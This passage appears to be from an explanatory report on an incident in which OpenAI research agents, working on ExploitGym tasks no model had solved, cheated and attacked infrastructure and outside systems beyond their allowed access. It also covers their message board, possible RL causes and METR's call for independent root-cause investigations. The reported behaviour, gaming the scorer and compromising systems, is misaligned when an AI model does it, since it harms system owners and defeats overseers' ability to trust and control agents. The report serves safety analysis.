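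The test conditions also had large effects on behaviour. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's production system prompt and surrounding software. The model's weights, and therefore its history of rewards, were the same in both settings.

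The incident is consistent with all the accounts of what RL does. The agents may have been pursuing the scorer's approval. They may have been repeating methods that had worked before, since OpenAI trained the research model while agents were already using the shared repository to communicate and reach the internet. Or training may have selected the character of a relentless hacker, which an explicit system prompt could replace with a more careful one.

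Outsiders can also see little of OpenAI's evidence. The critical commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that the company's report, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI published graphs of how often the behaviour occurred during training, but it explained the cause by looking back at past runs.

METR has since said that investigators looking for a root cause should be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR adds that removing parts of the training data and measuring the effect would also help. For this incident, investigators could return to a checkpoint from before the cheating increased and repeat the RL run without rewarding the episodes in which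 agents cheated. If the new model still attacked outside systems when it faced impossible tasks, those rewards would not have been necessary to produce the attacks.
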